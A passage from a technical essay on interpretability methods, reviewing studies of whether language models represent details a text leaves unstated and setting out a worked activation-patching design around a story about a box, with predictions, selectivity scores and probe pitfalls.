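A model that has to say what colour the coat is will name one in all three cases, so its answer doesn't show which case holds. Anyone running a causal test needs to find this out, because an edit that makes the coat red replaces a colour only if the model already had one for the coat.

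### What readers fill in

Psychologists have long disagreed about how much human readers add to a text. In 1992 Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff proposed a minimalist account, in which readers automatically draw only the inferences that connect neighbouring statements or rest on information they can retrieve quickly and easily. On this account, readers infer more only when they have a special purpose, such as answering a question. In 1994 Arthur Graesser, Murray Singer and Tom Trabasso defended a constructionist account, in which readers also try to explain why events happen and why the author mentions them, and look for an interpretation that makes the whole passage coherent.

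Both accounts predict that a reader of the boathouse passage will understand "him" in "to show him" as the constable. They differ on whether the reader will infer why the narrator hid the key. Constructionists predict that the reader will look for a motive, such as keeping somebody out of the boathouse. Minimalists hold that the reader need not infer one, because the sentences connect well enough without it. Neither account predicts that readers will routinely infer the coat's colour, since nothing in the passage depends on it. A model that represents no colour for the coat would therefore not be doing worse than a human reader.

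In an early causal study of such inferences in language models, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023), in *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, used pairs of sentences like this one:

> Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful.
>
> Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available.

Changing the last word changes who "he" is. The grammar doesn't settle it, so the reader has to know that a caller may fail to get through and that the person called may be busy. Pairs of this kind are known as Winograd schemas. Yamakoshi and colleagues built 200 pairs, each in four conditions:

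- Only the situational cue differs, as above.
- A grammatical cue is available as well. The sentence begins "They tried to call George", so "weren't" or "wasn't" also identifies the right person.
- Only the grammatical cue remains, and a mask hides the last word.
- The two endings are synonyms, such as "accessible" and "available", so the pronoun refers to the same person in both sentences.

They hid the pronoun and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two names in its place. Then they swapped activations between the two sentences, one position and layer at a time, and measured the effect as an odds ratio:

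E = [P(A) / P(B)] before the swap ÷ [P(A) / P(B)] after the swap

where A is the correct name and B the other one. If the model favours the correct name by 4 to 1 before the swap and the wrong one by 2 to 1 afterwards, E is 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8.

Most of the analysis used the largest version of ALBERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. When the cue was situational, ALBERT chose the right name in both sentences of a pair for only 31.5 per cent of pairs. GPT-4 scored 51.0 per cent, or 67.3 per cent when it reasoned in writing first, and people scored 94.1 per cent. These scores are now dated, but the swaps also traced how information from each kind of cue moved through ALBERT. With a situational cue, swaps at the cue word had a large effect in the early layers, and this effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps at other positions, such as a comma, mattered from the middle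 layers, and swaps at the two names from layer 9. With only a grammatical cue, the information went more directly from the verb to the hidden pronoun, and swaps at the pronoun had the largest effect from about layer 7. Yamakoshi and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of cue travel along at least partly distinct pathways.

Swapping between synonyms had no significant effect, so the results don't come merely from exchanging one word for another. But a model could still take a shortcut by associating "tasty" with pies and not with boats, whatever the rest of the sentence describes. The control doesn't rule this out, because a synonym of "tasty" would have the same association. Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, though they took a further analysis to suggest that such associations are unlikely to explain the effects.

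The experiment also tests only inferences that the model needs to predict the hidden pronoun. The model must work out who was unavailable, but it can ignore what sort of telephone Paul used. Yamakoshi and colleagues point out that any interpreter has to be "lazy" in this way, because nobody could list every property of a situation. Their results are therefore compatible with a model that leaves the coat's colour unspecified.

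### Sentences with two readings

A model might treat a sentence that leaves a detail open the same way as one that settles it. To test this, *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) introduces DUST, a dataset of 2,123 underspecified English sentences, each paired with a more specific version. For example, "Don't spend too much" is paired with "Don't spend too much cash".

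Their first experiment tested whether models can tell the two versions apart when the prompt explicitly mentions underspecification. Each prompt presented both sentences, labelling one as underspecified and the other as more specified. A second prompt swapped the labels, and a model was right if it gave the correctly labelled prompt the higher probability. Mistral 7B was right in 74 per cent of cases, Llama 2 in 65, OPT in 55 and GPT-2 in 53, while Flan-T5 did no better than chance. The prompt format wasn't the main obstacle, because the models averaged 75 per cent when the sentences expressed opinions and the labels were "positive" and "negative".

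The second experiment did not mention underspecification. The sentence "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope" leaves open who had the telescope, so "That is, Andrei had a telescope" and "That is, Danny had a telescope" should be about equally likely to follow. After "Danny looked at Andrei, who had a telescope", the model should clearly prefer the continuation about Andrei. Wildenburg and colleagues measured the difference between the two continuations in *perplexity*, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The difference was not significantly smaller after open sentences than after specific ones in any model.

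They suggest that the models may give an open sentence one default reading, as if it were settled. But the same models often failed to prefer the right continuation after a specific sentence, particularly when no linking words introduced the continuation. If a model misreads "who had a telescope", we can't tell from its results whether it treats "with a telescope" as settled. Wildenburg and colleagues allow for this explanation too. The measure is also weak because a model may rate a sentence about Danny as more likely than one about Andrei whatever comes before. Subtracting the difference between the two ratings when no sentence comes before would help.

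A follow-up should therefore include only sentences whose specific versions the model has been shown to understand. The models in the DUST study date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones would probably understand more of these versions, so more sentences could be included.

### Probabilities over hidden states

The possibility that a model represents a probability for each value has the most developed theory. It concerns *hidden Markov models*, processes that move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than keep a probability for each hidden state and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each token. Together, the probabilities are called the observer's *belief state*.

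Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the belief state as a row vector η with one probability per hidden state. For each token x there is a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After the observer sees x, its new belief state is

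η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point and sees "01". The 0 can't be the random digit, because the random digit is always followed by 0. So the next digit is the random one, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose instead that the observer sees "10". Either the 1 was fixed and the 0 random, so a 0 comes next, or the 1 was random and the 0 fixed, so a 1 comes next. These two cases are equally likely, so the next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1.

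The two observers make the same prediction for the next digit, but their belief states differ, and the difference affects their later predictions. If the next digit is a 1, the observer who saw "01" knows that a 0 will follow, while the observer who saw "10" knows that a random digit will follow. Keeping the two belief states distinct therefore helps even a network that predicts only one token at a time.

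Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on processes of this kind and used linear regression to predict the ideal observer's belief state from the activations. For a process with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal when plotted, and the regression recovered this fractal from the final residual stream. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fractal disappeared. In another process, many of the 36 possible belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token. Regression on any one layer of that network failed to recover the belief states, but regression on all the layers together succeeded. Distances between the recovered belief states matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95) and matched differences in the next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31).

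The experiment is limited as causal evidence because Shai and colleagues didn't edit the activations and, as they state, haven't shown how the network performs the updating. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves the second process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly, so the probabilities may be present in another form even if a linear probe doesn't find them.

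### From strings of letters to ordinary text

These networks had been trained only on the artificial processes, which had two or three tokens and three to five hidden states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary pretrained models by prompting them with long strings of the letters F, Q and V. The strings came from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed, so the strings are unlikely to have been in the training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

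Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the part of the activation space the probes had identified. When they patched or steered it with the appropriate belief state, the predictions stayed about as good as the untouched model's, but inserting an unrelated belief state made them substantially worse. So the models use this information for prediction, at least on strings of letters. But each string was 20,000 tokens long, and predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens before levelling off. A passage about a coat provides far less evidence, although the model has already learned a good deal about coats in training.

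Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program steered its activations at every token along one of eight directions. From one token to the next, the program had a 5 per cent chance of switching to one of the two neighbouring directions in a fixed ring, and otherwise kept the same direction. The steering slightly changed which words the model chose, but the text still looked natural. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the documents alone and probed it for the belief state of an ideal observer.

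The best layer gave an R² of 0.49. The probe identified the active direction correctly 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76.2 per cent for the ideal observer. A second transformer, trained on text in which the program could jump from any direction to any other, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test documents. Most of the first transformer's R² therefore comes from recognising the current direction from recent words, and the rest from learned patterns in which directions tend to follow one another.

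The planted variable affects every word, so each token gives some evidence about it, whereas the boathouse passage gives almost none about the colour of the coat. Natural text also has far more hidden variables than these experiments. Shai and colleagues expect a full belief state for natural language to need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a model could keep only a compressed version. It is unknown which details that version would keep.

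The theory also doesn't require a model to store probabilities for the coat's colour while it reads. A good predictor has to retain whatever in the earlier text affects what comes later. If nothing in the passage bears on the colour, the model has nothing to retain about it. When the story reaches a colour word, the model can work out from its weights how common black and grey coats are. Even if it did store these probabilities earlier, they would be nearly the same in every such passage, and a probe can't detect something that doesn't vary.

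To test whether a model represents probabilities, a researcher therefore needs passages that change how likely a detail is without determining it. For example, Marta's coat is more likely to be black if she is on her way to a funeral, and more likely to be yellow if she is about to go out in a fishing boat. If the model represents these probabilities before anyone asks about the coat, its activations should vary with them.

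### Guessing games

Guessing games can test whether a model represents a definite value that the text doesn't state. Shanahan and colleagues used the game of twenty questions to argue that a chatbot may never settle on an object. Two studies from 2026 report figures for similar games.

In Hangman, the host thinks of a secret word and the player guesses letters. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue that a chatbot can't host the game properly if it has access only to the visible conversation. Suppose the board shows "c_t" and the player guesses "a". The host must accept the letter if the secret is "cat" and reject it if the secret is "cut". But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the chatbot's reply probabilities are the same too, and they can't be right for both words.

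They tested four open models with the following procedure:

1. A program plays four turns as the guesser.
2. It copies the conversation into several branches, and in one of them asks the model to reveal its word.
3. In each of the other branches, it asks whether the secret is a particular word. The candidates are the revealed word and other words that fit the board, five in all.
4. The model passes if it says yes to the revealed word and no to all the others, and hasn't already given the secret away.

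In a second game with the same structure, the model played a patient with a hidden illness. Each of the four models was tested in 50 runs, and the table gives the range of their pass rates in percent.

| What the model could use | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation | 2 to 12 | 2 to 26 |
| The conversation and one of four systems that retrieve memories of it | 0 to 14 | 0 to 50 |
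| The conversation and all its earlier private reasoning | 82 to 98 | 16 to 82 |
| The conversation and private notes that it rewrote at every turn | 76 to 100 | 18 to 96 |

The contrast is clearest in Hangman, where the models mostly stuck to their secret word once they could keep a written record of it. Many reasoning models do choose a word in their private reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning, including the word, after each turn. However, a failure doesn't always mean that the model had no secret. The smallest model tended to deny every candidate, which would count as a failure either way.

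Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, examined what a later answer shows about an earlier state. The prompt told Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to choose one of ten numbered options secretly and to reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so each model was in the same state every time and could not have chosen 3 in one run and 7 in another. When the models later had to name their choice, their answers were spread over the ten options.

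When the prompt instead stated the secret choice, for example the number 8, the models gave it about 99.9 per cent of the answer probability. In another version, Shkolnikov sampled a choice from the model and added it to the conversation, and the model later preferred that choice in about 99 per cent of branches. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. This mistake can also make a belief seem to change over time. Luo and colleagues repeatedly asked models about a secret during a game and interpreted the changing answers as a drifting belief. In Shkolnikov's experiment, the answers drifted when no choice had been established, but the drift almost vanished when one had.

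Both arguments rule out a choice that varies from run to run, but neither rules out a default. A host that picked "cat" in every game could answer every guess consistently from the visible conversation alone. Similarly, a model might represent Marta's coat as black every time it reads the passage. Its state would then be identical in every run, as Shkolnikov's argument requires, and could include "black". A default is the kind of definite value to look for in a story, because the model has not been told to choose at random.

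Some later behaviour does depend on information present early. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that a model's internal states can predict, before it produces any output, whether it will decline to answer or make a formatting error. This is consistent with the guessing games, because those predictions can use differences between prompts, while all runs of a guessing game start from the same prompt.

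A model that reasons in writing can write down a colour and use it later, just as it can with a character's belief. To find out how the model represented the coat while reading, a researcher therefore has to use activations from before the reasoning begins.

### A probe that has to choose between red and blue

A probe with only two possible outputs can report a colour that the activations don't contain. Suppose that two numbers in the activations matter. The number c is 1 if the text gives the coat as red, −1 if it gives it as blue, and 0 if it doesn't give a colour. The number s is 1 for a winter scene and −1 for a summer scene. In the texts used to fit the probe, red coats happen to be more common in winter, so the probe gives some weight to the season:

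p(red) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2c + s)))

| Passage | 2c + s | p(red) | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red coat, winter | 3 | 0.95 | Red |
| Red coat, summer | 1 | 0.73 | Red |
| Blue coat, winter | −1 | 0.27 | Blue |
| Blue coat, summer | −3 | 0.05 | Blue |
| No colour given, winter | 1 | 0.73 | Red |
| No colour given, summer | −1 | 0.27 | Blue |

When the text doesn't give a coat's colour, the probe's colour score reflects the season instead. A winter scene with no stated colour scores 0.73, exactly the same as a summer scene with a red coat. That score could be mistaken for a sensible probability, although nothing in the activations represents the missing colour. Accuracy on passages that state the colour doesn't reveal the problem, because the probe gets all of those right.

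*Before the Choice* (2026) raises a related concern about reading several possible continuations from a model's activations. It reports that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found information about correct continuations that the model did not use, but warns that the decoder, the separate program that reads the activations, may have learned to reconstruct the alternatives from other information. Similarly, a probe that receives "funeral" could output the colour because it has learned that mourners wear black.

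### Open cases and the spread of continuations

A causal test should include passages that leave the probed detail open, and its probe should be able to answer "undetermined". For the coat, the researcher fits the probe on passages where the coat is red, passages where it is blue, and passages that leave its colour open, with the same mix of seasons in each group. Some of the open passages should mention a red scarf or a blue door, so that the probe can't succeed by checking for colour words. In some of the passages that settle the colour, it should follow from an earlier sentence, such as one saying that every coat in the house was red.

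The test should include more than one kind of unstated detail. Given the dispute about human readers, a model seems more likely to have a value for the narrator's motive, which would explain an event, than for the colour of the coat. If the probe finds "undetermined" for the coat, it may still find a value for the motive.

The label for the third outcome, "undetermined", comes from the text, not from the model. If the model represents the coat as red by default, the probe may learn to count "red without a colour word nearby" as undetermined, which would hide the default. The researcher should therefore also compare the probe's result with the model's own continuations. To do this, the researcher stops at the same point in the passage, adds an opening such as "Her coat was", and samples many continuations.

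The continuations have to be sorted by meaning, since "crimson" and "as red as a pillar box" both count as red. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) sets out a scheme that groups whole continuations in this way and turns them into a probability for each state. It has a separate category for continuations that express none of the states, which here would include "Her coat was still wet". With 200 samples, the standard error of a share near one half is

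√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, so a difference of one or two points between the probe and the samples means nothing.

The researcher should calculate the shares separately for each passage. If the model always makes the coat red in one passage and always blue in another, the pooled samples are half red and half blue, which looks like uncertainty even though the model gives the same answer every time for each passage.

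| Probe's reading before "Her coat was" | Sampled colours | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined | Several | The model has no colour yet and produces one when it needs to |
| Undetermined | Nearly always the same one | The model has a default that the probe misses, or a habit that takes effect only when it writes the colour |
| Probabilities that rise and fall with the samples from passage to passage | Several | The model represents a probability for each colour, or the probe works one out from other clues |
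| One colour, as strongly as when the text states it | Nearly always that colour | The model represents a definite colour |
| One colour, as strongly as when the text states it | Several | The probe is reading something else, such as the season |

Editing activations can settle some of the doubtful cases. The researcher can take the activations at the mention of the coat from a copy of the passage that makes it red, and insert them into the open passage, which doesn't state the colour. If the model uses them, most continuations should mention red. The reverse edit, from the open passage into the red one, should restore the open passage's spread of colours. If nearly all the continuations mention blue instead, the edit has replaced red with another colour rather than just removing it.

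Details the text leaves open can also help check edits to other facts. After an edit that moves the key from the jar to the well, Marta's coat should have the same mix of colours across continuations as before, within sampling error.

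## Putting the test together: a worked design

With a few changes, the story of Ann, Ben and the box can serve as a complete test. In the original version, the box held a coin or a key, Ann reported its contents correctly nine times in ten, and Ben guessed. Now the box can hold any small object, and the passage describes a case where Ann is wrong, so that the true contents, Ann's belief and Ben's belief each correspond to a different word.

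> The box was heavy. It held a ring. Ann looked inside in poor light and said it held a coin. Ben did not look. He said it held a key, and he would keep saying so whatever anyone showed him.

The passage leaves the colour of the box open. It comes in two versions with the same wording but different headings, "From a witness statement" and "From a short story". After either version, the model completes one of five sentences:

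- The narrator says that the box holds a ...
- Ann repeats her statement that the box holds a ...
- Ann looks again, in daylight, and says that the box holds a ...
- Ben says that the box holds a ...
- The narrator says that the colour of the box is ...

The right answers to the first four are "ring", "coin", "ring" and "key". The last has no right answer, only a range of plausible colours.

### Writing down the claim

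Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations represent what is in the box. The claim has to be more specific, for example, "In both the statement and the short story, the middle-layer activations at the word 'ring' represent what the narrator says is in the box." This version specifies the fact, the perspective, the frame and the place, and it could be wrong about any of them.

If the researcher replaces those activations with ones that represent the box as holding a pencil, the narrator's answer and what Ann says after looking again should both change to "pencil". Ann's repeated statement, Ben's line and the spread of colours should stay the same. The answer to "Did this really happen?" should also stay the same, which is yes for the witness statement and no for the short story.

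The edit affects Ann's two answers differently because they have different causes. When she looks in daylight, the object in the box determines what she sees and therefore what she says. Her first statement is already part of the passage, and she can repeat it without looking. The edit changes only the contents and leaves the rest of the record, including her words, as it was, even though she might not have mistaken a pencil for a coin if it had been there from the start. The contents don't affect Ben's answer, because he never looked and ignores whatever people show him. If his answer changes too, the edit has altered more than the contents.

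The second look is also hard to answer by copying, since no sentence in the passage connects Ann with the ring. Steele and colleagues told GPT-4o mini what colour a character believed an object to be, and then that somebody had repainted it. The model answered with the new colour 91 per cent of the time when the character saw the repainting, and with the old one 84 per cent of the time when she didn't. A model well behind the current ones can therefore usually make the distinction the second look requires.

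Each question about the object should be paired with one that the model can't answer by producing the inserted word. When the ring becomes a pencil, the answer to "Could the narrator write a note with the thing in the box?" should change from no to yes, while the answer to "Does Ben expect to be able to write with it?" should remain no. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, 2026) gives a reason to ask both kinds of question, because it found that a subspace fitted to conclusions a model draws from a rule changed what the model inferred, but this effect didn't match what the model reported.

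The researcher should also check that no edit changes the model's answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what pencils are made of. The test should then be repeated with the model instructed to answer as Ben, because an edit that works when the model describes Ben may not work when it plays him. Any probe used to choose where to edit needs fitting and checking under that instruction too.

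### Building the pairs of texts

For an edit to a single fact, the text that supplies the activations should differ by one word from the text that receives them. For example, "ring" becomes "pencil", "key" becomes "button", or "heavy" becomes "green". The last change states a colour that the passage had left open, without changing its length. The two words should have the same number of tokens, so that everything after them keeps its position. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this method, called symmetric token replacement, and reports tentative evidence that some other ways of making pairs cause a model to behave abnormally.

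For edits at the end of the question, two texts that differ by only one word are too similar. The text that supplies the edit should contain different objects in a different order, as in the experiment that changed "coffee" to "beer".

The test should use all six orders of the three claims about the contents with each of the two headings, which makes twelve layouts for each set of objects.

Some of the material must be held out of the fitting for testing. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that locate facts in a model's activations, splits its data in two ways. One split tests a method on new cities, people or objects in familiar sentence templates, and the other tests it on familiar entities in new templates. The box test needs both, since a subspace that works on new objects in the old sentences may still depend on those sentences.

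Before any edit, the researcher should discard the items the model gets wrong and examine the rest by speaker and by order of events, because an average can hide a shortcut. Steele and colleagues report that a model with 3 billion parameters was 94 per cent accurate on questions about what one character thinks another believes when the text contained a single colour. Its accuracy was 28 per cent when the text contained two colours and copying was no longer enough. On a simpler task about who saw what, Qwen2.5-3B scored 87 per cent, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which event came last.

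The second look adds a difficulty because the model must replace an older value. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had agents move unlocked files while a background job announced that a file's lock had changed, without giving its new state. When Qwen3-8B did not reason in writing, its answers about the locks favoured the outdated value, and 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock, compared with 1.4 to 2.3 per cent when it reasoned at each step.

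Written reasoning would therefore help with the second look but interfere with the edit. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave the agent reasoning written for a history with one different lock, the agent followed that reasoning even when it conflicted with the agent's own history. So it's safer to choose a model that can answer all five questions without written reasoning.

### Choosing where to intervene

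Replacing the vector for "ring" with the vector for "pencil" at the bottom of the network is the same as typing "pencil". Any model that can do the task will pass, so the researcher learns nothing about how it represents the box. At higher layers, information from "ring" could already have reached the tokens after it. If an edit at "ring" still changes the answer, later layers were still going to read the contents from that position. If the edit doesn't change the answer, other positions may already hold a copy.

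| Place of the edit | What a success suggests | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The word that states the fact | The model later fetches the value from this word | Other tokens may already hold copies |
| The rest of the passage | The model copied or worked out something before the question | The value may stay at its own word until the model needs it |
| The question, such as the speaker's name | These tokens help select a speaker or a fact | The selection may take place at the last token |
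| The last token, middle layers | The token carries a value, a reference to the passage or an instruction | The model may not have collected the information yet |
| The last token, final layers | The model is about to produce this word | The edit may have missed part of the output signal |

Tang and colleagues traced a route through several of these places in CodeLlama. Attention heads at the box number in the question collected the object's position in the list from an earlier mention of that box. Other heads passed that position to the last token, where a third group fetched the object itself. Editing only one of these places would have revealed only one stage of the process.

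To find the stages, a researcher can replace the activations for all the text up to some point, one layer at a time, and then move that point along. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) calls this *prefix patching*. A score near 1 means the prediction used some of the replaced activations at that layer, and a score near 0 means it used none. In the box test, the score for the passage should fall at the layers where the information moves from the passage's tokens to the question's.

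A variant of the story helps to show whether the model stores views as it reads or assembles them when it answers. Ann's second look is now in the passage instead of the question. The passage ends "Next morning Ann looked again, in daylight", and the question is what Ann says now. The researcher takes the activations for only that final sentence from the pencil version, where its wording is the same.

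- If Ann now says "pencil" and the narrator still says "ring", the model had updated Ann's view while reading, before anyone asked. This favours the speaker-relative hypothesis.
- If both say "pencil", the sentence carried a copy of the contents that both answers use.
- If both say "ring", the model had no updated view of Ann's that it used from this sentence. Answer-time assembly predicts this, although the view could also be stored elsewhere.

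### Predictions before the run

In the table, the contents change from a ring to a pencil, Ben's belief from a key to a button, and the colour from open (the same spread of colours as before) to green. The researcher makes these three edits in the passage and edits the speaker's identity at the last token, using a small subspace fitted to distinguish questions about different speakers.

| Edit | Hypothesis | Narrator reports | Ann repeats | Ann looks again | Ben says | Colour |
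|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Correct answers | ring | coin | ring | key | open |
| The box holds a pencil | Single-world, strict form | pencil | pencil | pencil | pencil | open |
| The box holds a pencil | Speaker-relative or answer-time assembly | pencil | coin | pencil | key | open |
| Ben believes it holds a button | Single-world, strict form | button | button | button | button | open |
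| Ben believes it holds a button | Speaker-relative or answer-time assembly | ring | coin | ring | button | open |
| The speaker is Ben | Single-world, strict form | no change | no change | no change | no change | open |
| The speaker is Ben | Speaker-relative or answer-time assembly | key | key | key | key | open |
| The box is green | All three | ring | coin | ring | key | green |

Correct answers before any edit rule out the strict form of the single-world hypothesis for the unedited passage. The rows for that hypothesis are still useful, because an edit may change activations that all four answers depend on. The other two hypotheses differ only in where the edits should work.

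For the edit to the speaker, the researcher copies from another story, in which Ben says "spoon". If the narrator's answer becomes "key", the edit copied Ben's identity, whereas an answer of "spoon" means it copied the answer itself. The edit to the colour tests the method rather than the hypotheses. If making the box green changes anyone's answer about the object, the swaps are changing more than the researcher intended.

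The same table should hold under both headings, but there is reason to expect some leakage between speakers and frames. In three model families, Steele found that a subspace fitted to control one of four contexts (counterfactual, belief, fictional and temporal) also controlled the others, much better than a random subspace did. An edit that makes Ben the speaker might therefore also change whether the model treats the passage as fiction. The researcher should write down a prediction for "Did this really happen?" next to every row.

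Prakash and colleagues show how to make such predictions exact. They wrote the steps they expected the network to follow as a small program, made the same replacement in the program and in the network, and measured how often the outputs matched. This share is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. According to the table, the pencil edit should leave two of the four answers about the object unchanged, so an edit that does nothing still scores 50 per cent if the researcher pools the four questions.

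The plan should also set numerical thresholds for success. Before running their replications on Mistral and OLMo-2, Steele and colleagues set a limit of 0.30 on how much of one router's effect the other could recover. For the box, a researcher might require the target answer to change by at least 0.5 and each answer that should stay the same to change by at most 0.1.

### A selectivity score

One number can compare the wanted change with the unwanted ones:

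selectivity = Δ_target − (1/n) Σ Δ_stay

Δ_target is the average rise in the probability of the predicted new answer across the pairs of texts. Each Δ_stay is the average size of the change in an answer that should stay the same, measured pair by pair so that rises and falls don't cancel. The number of such answers is n.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pencil edit raises the probability of "pencil" in the narrator's answer by 0.80. Ann's repeated statement changes by 0.10 and Ben's line by 0.06. The selectivity is

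0.80 − (0.10 + 0.06)/2 = 0.72.

If Ann's statement had changed by 0.75 and Ben's line by 0.70, it would be

0.80 − (0.75 + 0.70)/2 = 0.075.

The target changed equally in both cases, so a study that measured only the narrator's answer would report the two edits as equally successful, even though the second changed nearly everything else too.

The benchmark by Huang and colleagues has a similar measure. *Cause* is the share of target answers that change to the new value, *Iso* is the share of other answers that stay correct, and *Disentangle* is the average of the two. If the changes in the selectivity score are also shares of answers, then

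Disentangle = (1 + selectivity)/2,

and the two invented cases score 0.86 and about 0.54. On this scale, 0.5 stands for no selectivity at all. An edit that does nothing and an edit that changes every answer equally both score 0.5, or 0 in selectivity, so a study has to report the separate changes along with the score.

When the story ties one answer to another, it is correct for both to change, so the test shouldn't require the answer about Ann's second look to stay the same. Huang and colleagues deliberately include properties that depend on one another, such as a city's country and its continent, and warn that a model may not keep two properties fully separable.

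A researcher can also inflate the score by adding questions that no edit could affect. Suppose Ben's line changes by 0.80, as much as the target, and the researcher adds eight unrelated questions whose answers don't change. The mean unwanted change is then 0.80/9 ≈ 0.09, and the selectivity still looks good at 0.71. Reporting the largest unwanted change, here 0.80, prevents this.

Probabilities can also conceal an unwanted effect on an answer that the model gives confidently. If only two words compete, the probability of the new word is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is its log-odds against the old one. An edit that adds 2 to d raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73 when d starts at −1, but only from 0.007 to 0.047 when d starts at −5. The first increase is about eleven times as large, even though the edit changed the log-odds by the same amount. If Ben's "key" is the confident answer, the edit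 will therefore look selective when it isn't. For this reason, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including at least one measure that is roughly linear in the network's raw scores, such as the difference between the scores of two words.

That difference has two parts, and the results should include both. When Ying and colleagues steered a model towards correct answers, the useful directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer and left that of the right answer unchanged.

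The open colour needs a different measure, since it has no original answer. The researcher can compare each colour's share of the samples before the edit (p_i) and after it (q_i) using the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|. This distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no colour in common. Sampling noise alone makes it larger than zero. With five equally likely colours and 200 samples on each side, the expected distance is about 0.08 even if the edit has no effect. As a baseline, the researcher can draw a second set of samples without the edit and measure its distance from the first.

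### If every answer about the object changes

If all four answers about the object are "pencil" after the pencil edit, they share whatever the researcher replaced. This doesn't show that the model has a single world, because it gave three different objects before the edit, and something must have kept them apart. Steele and colleagues point out that editing only their value slot would reveal no separation between belief and reality, since the models they tested separate the two at the question. The edit to the speaker's identity can reveal such an arrangement. If it still changes the narrator's answer to Ben's, the model combines a shared value with a separate selection of the speaker.

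The same pattern also appears when the researcher edits the last token in the final layers, but only because that edit inserts the finished word into every answer. If the answers turn into a mixture of unrelated words, the edit has probably just damaged the computation.

### If only one speaker's answer changes

If an edit changes Ben's line from "key" to "button" and leaves the rest unchanged under both headings, the activations carry something about Ben that the model can use separately from the facts. This could be only a record of the sentence he spoke. To test for wider effects, the researcher can change Ben's object to a pencil and ask whether he expects to be able to write with it. Even a yes wouldn't prove that the model had stored a belief for Ben while reading, because it could have retrieved the word and drawn the inference when asked.

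The result for answers may not hold for actions. Mouseli and Moayedi found that their agents' answers about the locks and their actions depended on different parts of the prompt. A model might say that Ben expects a pencil but, when playing Ben, still try to open a door with the thing in the box.

The pencil edit can also change only what the narrator says, while Ann still says "ring" after her second look. Then the edited activations represent the narrator's report rather than a fact Ann could discover by looking. Without the second look, researchers would miss this difference and claim too much.

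### If nothing changes until the model reads the question

Here, edits to the passage after the word "ring" have no effect at any layer, while edits to the question or the last token change the answer. This pattern is expected under answer-time assembly. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern using probes. They could not decode a box's updated contents from the instruction that had just changed them, or the contents of every box from the last token.

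The model may still have represented something about the box before the question. The word "ring" was available all along, and the model may have linked it to the box. The model might also hold several copies of a value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* distinguishes tests of sufficiency from tests of necessity. Copying the pencil activations into the ring text tests whether they are enough to change the answer, and removing them from the pencil text tests whether they are needed to keep it. If two positions hold the fact, replacing either one alone may leave the answer unchanged in both tests, even though the model uses both positions. In a range of layers, for example, edits to who could see whom worked only when the researchers changed the passage and the question together.

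Asking the question can also create the value the researcher wants to measure. Lampinen and colleagues could not rule out that asking a question changes a model's activations, for example by changing the role the model plays. A value that appears only with the question may be a product of its wording, so the researcher should try several wordings.

### If the effect reverses under the other heading

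Suppose a fixed steering vector pushes the narrator's answer towards "pencil" in the witness statement and away from it in the short story, much as one vector pushed answers about chakras in opposite directions before and after a conversation. The vector then doesn't have the same meaning in both frames. The claim is limited to the witness statement, where the result still holds. The reversal doesn't show that the model believes the opposite in fiction.

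A good next step is to swap activations between two texts with the same heading. If the swap works under both headings, the model uses the contents in both frames but encodes them differently. If it works only in the witness statement, the model may process the story in another way. Fitting a separate vector for each frame is also worthwhile, since narrow directions steered slightly better than a general one in the experiments on kinds of truth.

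A weaker effect under one heading is less informative than a reversal. In the same experiments, steering had the least effect on questions where the model initially favoured the wrong answer and the most effect where it was already confident of the right one. Before attributing a difference to fiction, the researcher should compare items on which the model was equally confident under both headings.

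### The right answer by the wrong route

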